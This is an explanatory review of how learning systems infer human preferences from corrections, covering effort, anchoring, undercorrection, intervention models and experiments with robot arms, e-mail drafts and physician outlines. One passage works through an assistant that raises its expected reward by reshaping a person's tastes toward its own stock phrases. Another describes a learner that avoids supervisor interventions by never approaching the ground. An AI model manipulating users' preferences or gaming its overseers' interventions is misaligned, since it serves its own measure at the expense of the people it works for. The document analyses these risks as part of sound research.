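The grid-world study tried two assumptions. The first was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the researchers trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then let it adapt. This raised the average reward from 2.6% to 86.4% of the maximum. The second was that the goal is known for some tasks. The network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others, which gave 89.5%. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator instead gave 79.7%.

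Both methods also assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks. This is a strong assumption for corrections, since someone who rewrites a cover letter thoroughly may barely glance at a note to a colleague. The demonstrators were also programs, and nobody has shown that a few thousand tasks would be enough to learn a real person's biases, or that a real person would complete that many.

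A weaker assumption can be enough if the learner only needs to know which option is best. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how the standard models can be wrong about people without misleading the learner. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly identify the best behaviour if people take the best action more often than any other in every situation, however they divide their mistakes among the other actions.

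If someone prefers "Hi", the learner will get the greeting right if they change "Dear" to "Hi" in 60% of e-mails, but wrong if they do so in only 40%. To rank all the options correctly, and not just find the best one, the learner must be right about everything except possibly β.

Another approach is to list the possible errors in advance and estimate them together with the preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing repeated games. Its list includes repeating earlier actions, looking only one step ahead and occasional lapses. A fixed list excludes the absurd planners, but the learner will attribute any error that isn't on the list to the preferences. If the list for an e-mail assistant included laziness but not anchoring, the learner could mistake a "Dear" that resulted from anchoring for a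 real preference.

Combining several kinds of feedback can also help. If the assistant shows two complete e-mails, one with "Dear" and one with "Hi", choosing either takes one click, so laziness is no longer a reason to keep "Dear". But this helps only if the different kinds of feedback have different biases. A user who has read "Dear" for months may be as anchored to it when rating e-mails as when editing them.

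Observing people in more situations reduces some kinds of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that data from several environments can narrow down the reward function if we know how people plan. If we don't, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because the policy π already specifies what a person does in every situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty in economics, where researchers also usually start by assuming that people are rational.

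### Is saving effort a mistake?

The person who leaves "Dear" because changing it is too much trouble has arguably made no mistake, since people want to save effort. In the effort model, λ is part of what the person is trying to minimise, so stopping short is their best choice. The idea extends to mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the proposal that many apparent biases are sensible ways to use limited thinking, but they expect it to be extremely hard to apply in practice.

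A choice can be right for the person and still mislead the learner. Suppose someone prefers "Hi" but accepts an assistant's "Dear" because changing it isn't worth the effort. If the assistant had written "Hi" in the first place, they would have had the greeting they prefer with no work. The learner should therefore account for the effort of editing when it interprets the choice, but leave it out when it decides which greeting the person wants. Effort still matters to what the assistant should do overall, because people would like to make fewer edits.

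The uncorrected greeting also suggests that the person cares less about "Hi" than about the few seconds it would take to type it. If the assistant could fix only the greeting or a wrong date, it should fix the date.

Effort aversion looks more like an error when people wouldn't endorse its effect. In the experiments with moving dots, a stiff handle changed people's spoken answers even though speaking was no harder, so the change saved them no effort. Similarly, someone might skip an edit because they overestimate how long it will take, and later wish they had made it.

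### Can a draft create a real preference?

*Three anchorings* shows that it can be hard to tell a bias from a preference even with anchoring, which seems more clearly a mistake. In its first case, people think of the last two digits of their social security number before saying how much they would pay for some chocolates, and higher digits lead to higher prices. Almost everyone calls this a bias. In another case, a rude seller lowers the price people will pay, and people would probably disagree about whether that is a bias. If the price falls because the chocolates taste disgusting, nobody would call it one. In each case, changing one detail changes the price, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal which details ought to matter.

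A draft could resemble any of these. It may suggest a phrase that the writer had never thought of but likes on reflection, much as people come to enjoy music by hearing it. That taste is real even though the draft caused it. The people who were satisfied with their edited wedding vows might still have been satisfied a year later. Starting from a blank page isn't neutral either, since the writer may fall back on phrases from other people's e-mails.

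But if the same person would have come to like "Hi" just as much after seeing "Hi", the learner has only picked up what the assistant happened to write. Treating every such taste as genuine also gives the machine a reason to shape people's tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine overrides someone's goals if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves those goals badly. They show that doing this can raise the machine's expected reward even when it is not confident that the new preference is real.

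Suppose an assistant expects a person's satisfaction to be 5 out of 10 if it tries to learn their own style. It could instead get them used to its stock phrases, which it can produce perfectly. It estimates a 20% chance that the new taste would be genuine, which would make their satisfaction 10, and an 80% chance that it wouldn't be, which would make their satisfaction 4. Their expected satisfaction is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, so the assistant does better by its own measure if it changes the person.

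Experiments can test whether a taste lasts, whether it depends on an arbitrary starting point, and whether the person still endorses it after learning where it came from. A taste that fails all three tests is a poor goal for a machine, although experiments can't show which influences on a taste are legitimate.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Some biases cannot be detected from ordinary behaviour, however long a learner watches. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns which ones succeed. If two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time but the user overlooks half of the successes, the user will behave exactly like an attentive user whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time. Programs that tried to use these users' choices to tell them apart did no better than guessing.

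Intervening can help tell a bias from a preference, but only if the intervention suits the bias. Biechy and colleagues also simulated users with confirmation bias, who tend to dismiss the failures of an option they already believe in. When the researchers made that option fail repeatedly, unbiased users gave it up while biased users kept choosing it. Sixteen forced failures separated the two groups well, but Biechy and colleagues consider that many in a row far too disruptive for real use. Forced failures also don't reveal a tendency to overlook successes, because a user with that bias sees failures correctly.

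Corrections allow gentler tests. The table shows what each explanation of the untouched greeting predicts.

| Test | Likes "Dear" | Can't be bothered | Draft changed their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an e-mail with no draft | Writes "Dear" | Writes "Hi" | Writes "Hi" |
| Edit a draft that begins with "Hi" | Changes it to "Dear" | Leaves "Hi" | Leaves "Hi" |
| Edit a "Dear" draft with a one-click switch to "Hi" | Leaves "Dear" | Switches to "Hi" | Leaves "Dear" |
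| Name the best greeting before and after seeing a "Dear" draft | "Dear" both times | "Hi" both times | "Hi", then "Dear" |

**Unaided work** shows whether the person would have produced the same thing anyway. If they write "Hi" on their own but leave "Dear" in drafts written for them, a long-standing preference for "Dear" can't explain why they didn't change it. But unaided work doesn't distinguish laziness from anchoring. The emissions experiment lacked this control.

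**Varying the starting output** tests for a fixed ideal. Suppose a person lowers a mug from 20 cm to 17 cm. If they want it at 17 cm and correct exactly, they will also lower it to 17 cm when it starts at 30 cm. If they want it at 10 cm but close only 30% of the gap (a gain of 0.3), they will lower it from 30 cm to 24 cm. If the gain is constant, corrections from two starting heights are enough to calculate both the gain and the ideal.

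The starting points should lie on both sides of the person's likely ideal. Suppose people are correcting the height at which a machine holds a mug above a table. Someone who wants it at 10 cm but always stops 7 cm short will leave it at 17 cm whether it starts at 20 or 30 cm, and so will someone who wants it at 17 cm. If the mug starts on the table, the first person will raise it to 3 cm and the second to 17 cm. But the test can't establish why someone stops short, since effort, anchoring and sensible reliance on the machine can all produce the same shortfall.

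**Changing the effort a correction takes** tests whether effort limits the correction. In the quadratic effort model, a gain of 0.3 means that λ is 2.33. If motors in the arm halve the effort term, the gain should rise to 0.46, and the person should lower the mug from 20 cm to 15.4 cm. If the robot's choice has shifted their judgement and effort plays no part, they will still stop at 17 cm. In text, it is hard to change only the effort. A button marked "Hi" makes the edit easier, but it also reminds the person that "Hi" is an option, which could weaken the anchor.

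**An assigned goal** rules out the possibility that people stopped correcting because they liked the result, which is how researchers could measure a gain of 0.3 in the bladder study. But the goal has to leave room for judgement. If people are told to begin every e-mail with "Hi", the draft has nothing to influence. People may also work less carefully towards someone else's goal than towards their own, so a gain measured this way may not carry over to their own e-mails.

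Asking people for their judgement before they see a draft helps separate anchoring from saving effort. If someone says "Hi" before seeing the draft, leaves "Dear" in place and still says "Hi" afterwards, they are saving effort. If their answer changes to "Dear", the draft has changed their judgement. That change could still be rational, for example if they assume the assistant knows their workplace's conventions. Telling them a program chose the greeting at random removes that reason, as the wheel of fortune did in Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration. Asking first may also affect what people do next, because they like to be consistent.

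### Reducing the bias in practice

Hiding the machine's answer until people have given their own can also prevent anchoring. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labelled short texts in 11 languages by what each text implied about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was a parent or a vegetarian. They made their first judgements without seeing a language model's labels. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

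This order keeps much of the model's benefit. People had made the project's original annotations in large batches. Most of the labels they applied were right, but for many attributes they had missed about half of the texts that should have had the label. The model caught some of these omissions.

The project had no group that saw the model's labels first, so it doesn't show how much anchoring the design prevented. The researchers had also used a model to help refine the annotation guidelines, so a model could still have influenced people indirectly. The method takes more human work than checking suggestions, because a person has to do the whole task before the machine's answer is useful.

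An easier option is to show the suggestion but ask for a reason. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with students who had written short proposals for a data analysis. A language model gave each student eight suggestions, four of which were deliberately flawed. One of these cited an invented theory. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

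| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be chance, but acceptance of flawed ones clearly fell. So the students became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious. Deciding on each suggestion separately seemed to make little difference by itself. In another group, where students could accept all the suggestions at once, 32% did.

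In the emissions experiment, extra typing made people miss more errors, probably because they had to type only when they rejected a suggestion. Tao and colleagues required a reason for either answer, so people could not avoid the work by choosing one over the other.

It isn't clear that writing reasons is what helped, because students who had to write them also spent much longer on the task, and the request may have hinted that some suggestions were wrong. Tao and colleagues suggest comparing them with students who do an equal amount of writing that doesn't involve evaluating anything. The share of flawed suggestions was also unusually high, so the acceptance rates don't apply to everyday use.

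Many of the students' written reasons were too thin to help a learner tell a bias from a preference. Some students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and others rejected every flawed suggestion with the same comment, "Not really necessary". Of the students who rejected the invented theory, 18 objected only that it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it, and 14 mentioned that it might be false. A learner that treated those 18 objections as complete would look for an invented theory that supported the student's argument.

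## Which model of the corrector to assume

A learner can't run an experiment every time someone edits an e-mail or pushes a robot arm, so for most corrections it has to rely on a bias model. Researchers have proposed many such models, which differ in what information about the person they require and in how badly they fail when they are wrong.

The mug example makes the models of the corrector easy to compare. The robot carries the mug at 20 cm, and the person wants it at 10 cm but lowers it only to 17 cm.

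### Accidents and habits

The corrector is usually assumed to be Boltzmann-rational with a fixed β. This model needs no data about the person and works for any task with a reward function, but in this example it estimates the ideal as 17 cm. Fitting β to each person and each kind of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues did, lowers the learner's confidence in that estimate. But the fitting requires some tasks with known goals, and it still doesn't reveal that the person stopped short.

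Both versions treat each mistake as a new accident. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the learner already knows the person's goal, the Boltzmann model predicts the shortest route on the fifth day just as confidently as on the first. But people have habits, so Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

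P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. The learner starts out expecting the person to follow a policy with high J(π), then updates its beliefs about which policy this person follows. Suppose 10% of people habitually take the long route, the rest habitually take the short one, and everyone takes the other route on 5% of days. The learner gives the long route a 14% chance on the first day, 66% after seeing the person take it once, and 95% after seeing them take it four times.

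There are far too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to produce a varied set of good ones. They trained a second network on these policies to predict a player's next action from the player's earlier actions. They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as one trained on other people's games, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

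The researchers also trained artificial teammates with each model and paired them with a simulated human player. The teammates trained with the new model did consistently better. It made little difference whether teammates could remember the player's earlier actions, so adapting to individual habits may not explain the advantage.

For corrections, the main benefit would be less overconfidence. After 100 identical corrections, a Boltzmann learner is very confident in 17 cm, even with the best-fitting β. A learner that treats stopping at 17 cm as a single habit in effect counts the 100 corrections as one piece of evidence, so it stays as unsure as it was after the first. Laidlaw and Dragan didn't test this because they assumed known goals and left inferring them to future work.

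### Effort and sequences of corrections

An explicit effort penalty reveals the direction of the error, and with the right λ the learner finds the right height from one correction. The same calculation works for anchoring if the person always closes the same share of the gap. But it makes the error from overshoot much worse. If someone accidentally pushes the mug down to 8 cm, the learner multiplies that correction by 3.33 too and infers an ideal height 20 cm below the table.

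Another difficulty is that people often can't fix everything with one push. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) studied two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. A person could push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm to the left squeezed or stretched the bag, and pushing the second restored its shape. A learner that interprets the first push in isolation concludes that the person doesn't care about the bag.

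Their model scores the whole sequence:

D = Σ ρ^(K−t) · R(ξₜ) − λ Σ ‖uₜ‖²

K is the number of corrections, ξₜ is the path after correction t, R is its reward, and uₜ is the push. The factor ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, gives earlier paths less weight, so the person can accept a limited temporary loss for a better final result. The probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(D).

Suppose the learner starts out unsure whether the person cares about the bag's shape. Moving either arm to the left earns 1 point, and a person who cares loses 2 points while the bag is stretched. The person pushes one arm and then the other. If the learner compares each push with doing nothing, it ends up with a 32% probability that the person cares. If it instead compares the pair of pushes with pushing only once or not at all, and gives the first result half weight, the probability is 55%.

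To calculate the probabilities, the learner also needs the best score the person could have achieved under each possible goal. The method estimates this in advance by trying random times for the corrections and optimising the pushes. The estimate includes the effort cost, which the shortcut in Losey and colleagues' update rule drops. For a single correction to the mug, the estimate matches the exact solution.

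Nine people corrected the real robot arms in five trials each, and the learner had to choose among three possible goals. It chose correctly 82% of the time with the sequence model, 53% with a model that used only the final path, and 31%, about chance, with a model that treated corrections as independent. In an online study with 15 people, the final path was almost as informative as the sequence when there was one simulated robot, because people could correct its path almost perfectly, but it was much less informative when there were two.

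These results show that the order of corrections matters, but they don't show that the model handles undercorrection. The learner had only three candidate goals, so it didn't have to infer how far anyone wanted to move anything. Li and colleagues also told participants to correct the robots as well as possible with as little effort as possible, which is what the model assumes people do.

### Better than before

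The preference reading does not require an estimate of effort. Its conclusion that the ideal is below 18.5 cm is true whether the person was saving effort or anchored.

Designers can easily add a stronger assumption by accident. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey) trains a reward model to score each correction above both the path it replaced and small random variations of the correction itself. The second comparison brings back the copying learner's mistake. In the mug example, 17 cm should score above both 16 cm and 18 cm, which implies that the ideal is close to 17 cm.

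Even the weaker assumption, that a correction improves on what the robot was doing, can fail. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied people supervising a simulated robot and found that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. About 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from success than when the person took over. The robot might have done even worse alone, and a person who preferred a different solution would also score badly. But a learner should still treat improvement as likely rather than certain.

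Wang and Fitzgerald applied the same assumption in more detail. They compared the corrected path with the original at 30 matching points instead of once as a whole. This reduced the average divergence between the inferred and true goals from 0.70 to 0.07, where 0 is a perfect match. They also assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in. This helped predict when the next correction would come, but adding it to the point-by-point comparison didn't significantly improve goal inference. Their learner already had some information about how people make corrections, because the researchers had trained it on corrections with known goals.

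### When people step in

None of these models explains silence. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do:

P(step in) = Φ(Q_person − Q_robot − c)

Q is the value of an action, and c reflects the effort of stepping in. Φ turns the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The full model averages over the actions that the person and robot might take. It uses the robot's expected action because people usually have to decide before they see what the robot does. For example, someone may grab the robot's arm because they think it is about to hit a glass jar, even if it would have stopped.

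If c is 2, the person steps in 16% of the time when the robot's expected action is 1 point worse than their own, and 84% of the time when it is 3 points worse. If these two cases were equally likely beforehand, silence raises the probability of the 1-point case to 84%. The learner can therefore use silence as evidence of a smaller error without treating it as approval.

On a real robot, the method learned to put a block through a matching hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each, while competing methods improved little. In a separate study with ten people, it predicted interventions better than a plain neural network. The simulated tests were less demanding, because the simulated people followed the same intervention model that the learner assumed. The researchers also had to choose c for each task.

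Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people's decisions depend on more than the present moment. Teegavarapu and colleagues proposed that people are more likely to intervene when the robot has made too little progress over its last few steps. On new data, this model predicted 61% of the moments when people were intervening, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the robot's latest action. But when it predicted an intervention, it was right only 17.5% of the time, compared with 11% for the other model. It also measures progress towards a known goal, so it is more useful for simulating people than for inferring what they want.

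People also differ in how long they wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping, while one experienced participant deliberately gave the robot time to solve the problem.

A simpler approach is to train the robot to avoid interventions without modelling why they happen. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows why this can fail. In one simulation, a supervisor steps in only when a spacecraft descends too fast near the ground, so the spacecraft can avoid every intervention by never approaching the ground. If the supervisor stepped in after every departure from the best action, only the best policy would avoid interventions, but when people step in less often, more bad policies avoid them too.

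Their solution penalises both interventions and departures from the robot's original policy. They prove that the best policy under these penalties never leads to more interventions than the original one. In their tests, the combined penalty improved performance more consistently than penalising interventions alone, especially when interventions were rare. But the original policy still determines any behaviour that people leave uncorrected. A robot that starts out carrying the mug at 12 cm will keep doing so if nobody bothers to correct it.

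### Making the update rule more robust

Mehta, Meng and colleagues, in *StROL*, change the learner's update rule so that it tolerates more mistakes. Let e be the difference between the true weights and the current estimate, and s the change the learner makes after a correction. The estimate gets closer to the truth when

‖s‖² < 2 e · s

With a single weight, the step must go in the right direction and be less than twice as long as needed. The rescaling learner has the same limit.

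The method adds a second term to the usual update. Before the robot interacts with real people, a neural network learns this term from simulated people who make random errors while teaching various goals. The training favours steps that satisfy the condition. The designer supplies the simulated people and a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each goal.

What the robot infers can depend heavily on the prior. Under a prior that people want mugs at either 10 cm or 30 cm, even a clumsy push from 20 cm to 17 cm clearly points to 10 cm. But someone who really wants the mug at 17 cm may be unable to teach the robot that. To limit this problem, the researchers cap the added term at the size of the original update, so the total step can at most double. For a copying learner and a person with a gain of 0.3, each correction could then remove at most 60% of the error instead of 30%.

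In simulations of a robot arm, the new rule led to lower regret than all the other methods, even when the simulated people were much noisier and more biased than those in training. In a driving simulation, it no longer had a clear advantage under those conditions. With the wrong prior, it did about as well as the other methods in both simulations.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm three tasks. This method led to less correction time and lower regret than either the one-feature rule or the method that tests whether a push is relevant. The prior included two of the three tasks, so the robot started with a good estimate of what people might want. The simulated people used in training had no consistent bias, so the study shows that the method tolerates human error in general, but not that it had learned to recognise undercorrection.

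### The models against the biases

No experiment has compared all these models on the same corrections, so the ratings below come from their formulas. "Handles" means the learner can find the right goal if its settings are correct. "Cautious" means the learner draws a weaker conclusion, which is usually safe. "If added" means the designer has to build in the bias or keep updating a setting. "Misled" means the learner mistakes the bias for a preference.

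| Model | Stopping short | Threshold | Anchoring | Overshoot | Unintended change | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, fixed β | Misled | Misled | Misled | Misled | Misled | Misled |
| Boltzmann, fitted β | Cautious at first | Misled | Cautious at first | Cautious at first | Cautious at first | If added |
| Distribution over policies | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious | Misled |
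| Effort penalty | Handles | If added | Handles | Misled | Misled | If added |
| Better than before | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious up to a gain of 2 | Misled | Cautious |
| Intervention threshold | Misled | Handles | Misled | Misled | Misled | If added |
| Sequence of corrections | Handles | If added | Handles | If the person repairs it | If the person repairs it | If added |
| Robust update | If added | Cautious | If added | If added | If added | If added |
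| Gain measured for each person | Handles | If added | Handles | Handles | Misled | If added |

The effort and sequence models handle anchoring only if the gain is constant.

### One gain for thirteen physicians

The physicians who corrected bladder outlines for Guberina and colleagues removed 30% of the error on average (a gain of 0.3), but the best removed 57% and the worst essentially none. A learner could copy each correction as given, estimate the full error by assuming every physician has a gain of 0.3 and dividing by that, or first measure each physician's own gain and divide by that instead.

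Four calibration tasks, each with a known answer and a 10 mm error, would let us estimate the gain of a physician whose corrections vary by 2 mm to within about 0.1, two times out of three. The table shows how much of the error would remain on average.

| Physician's true gain | Copy the correction | Divide by 0.3 | Divide by a gain measured in four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 4.3 mm | 9 mm on the other side | Usually about 2 mm or less |
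| 0.3 | 7 mm | 0 mm | Usually 5 mm or less |
| 0 | 10 mm | 10 mm | Can't be estimated |

The shared gain is exactly right for the average physician, but applying it to the best physician's corrections produces more than twice the error of copying them unchanged. Measuring each physician's gain on four tasks fixes most of this problem. The tasks also help identify physicians whose corrections contain no information about the right boundary, which no bias model can recover. The hospital could ask those physicians to draw the outline from scratch. A rule that set aside anyone with a measured gain below 0.2 would catch about 98% of physicians with a true gain of zero, but also 16% of those with a true gain of 0.3.

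Knowing the gain helps less with a single correction, because dividing by 0.3 turns 2 mm of random variation into 6.7 mm. Rescaling one correction from the average physician therefore leaves a typical error of 6.7 mm, only slightly better than the 7.3 mm left by copying it. If the software started less than about 9 mm off, copying would be more accurate. Rescaling helps much more when corrections are pooled. With ten corrections of the same 10 mm error, the typical error falls to 2.1 mm with rescaling but only to 7.0 mm with copying.

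Calibration tasks also have to resemble the real work. A 10 mm error is easy to measure but unusually large, and people may remove a different share of small errors. Measuring the gain as precisely with 2 mm errors would take 100 tasks instead of four. A hospital would also need to repeat some tasks later in the day to detect fatigue.

Predicting people's habits from a questionnaire would be easier. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, tried this with ratings instead of corrections. They recruited 46 people in a university building and asked them 28 questions about their personality, education, experience with robots and similar traits. Participants then rated short stretches of a simulated robot's behaviour on a five-point scale. A neural network given only the robot's performance predicted 33% of the ratings exactly. Adding the questionnaire answers raised this to 56%.

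This doesn't show that the questionnaire would work for someone new. The researchers split the 4,655 ratings at random, so the network had usually seen many other ratings by the same person. Twenty-eight answers are almost enough to identify someone, so the network may have learned how each participant used the scale. The traits were weak predictors. The strongest, experience with robots, had a correlation of 0.25 with accurate ratings, which could be chance in a group of 46. Among the physicians, too, experience explained only a small part of the differences in gain. The improvement Fang and colleagues found is therefore better evidence for measuring individuals than for guessing from their background.

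### A detailed model or few assumptions

Researchers disagree about how much a learner should assume about the person correcting it. Laidlaw and Dragan give a strong reason to model people in detail. A model that can't explain what people do when their goal is known can't reliably infer their goal when it is unknown. A learner that assumes less also needs more corrections, which it may never get if the person stops once the mug is nearly right.

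The case for assuming little about the corrector is that detailed models are often wrong. When Teegavarapu and colleagues changed how their simulated people decided to intervene, the ranking of the learning methods changed too, so a researcher who trusted the wrong simulation would have chosen the wrong method for real people. Wang and Fitzgerald compared their preference-based learner with a version of MILE that they had adapted to the same task. The MILE version became significantly worse at inferring goals for people it hadn't seen in training, while their learner did not. The adapted version may not represent the original fairly, but we would expect this result if the more detailed model had learned habits that other people don't share.

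However, a learner that assumes little about people often has to assume more about their goals. Pronovost and colleagues rely on the robot's original policy to choose among the behaviours that nobody corrects, and Mehta and colleagues rely on a list of likely goals. These assumptions are good for a factory robot with a few known tasks but less suitable for an e-mail assistant, whose users may want things its designer never considered.

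The disagreement matters much less when a machine can measure success for itself. Teegavarapu and colleagues gave their robot a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for actions that people had shown it. The bonus encouraged the robot to try those actions but didn't require it to keep them. This worked better than imitating the corrections, except that imitation was competitive when a simulated supervisor was perfect. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), a robot used human corrections to decide when to adjust its movements and in which directions, while a task reward determined the exact adjustment. In 12 attempts at each of three tasks, it succeeded 12, 7 and 8 times, compared with 3, 5 and 3 times when it imitated the corrections directly. However, machines can't measure success for themselves when it depends on personal preferences, such as how high someone likes their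 mug or how formal they want to sound.

For goals like these, the "better than before" model is the safest starting point if people will correct the machine repeatedly. The gain is worth measuring when each output gets only one correction, as with training data, and the same few people do most of the correcting. If the gain is uncertain, assuming a high one is safer.

The learner can then improve its estimate as it works. Suppose someone with a gain of 0.57 wants the mug at 10 cm and lowers it from 20 cm to 14.3 cm. A learner that assumes a gain of 0.3 will carry the mug at 1 cm on the next trip, and the person will raise it by 5.1 cm. The change of direction shows that the assumed gain was too low, and the learner can calculate the true gain and the ideal height from the two corrections. This doesn't work for someone who never corrects the machine, because the learner can't distinguish them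 from someone who is satisfied without a task that has a known answer.
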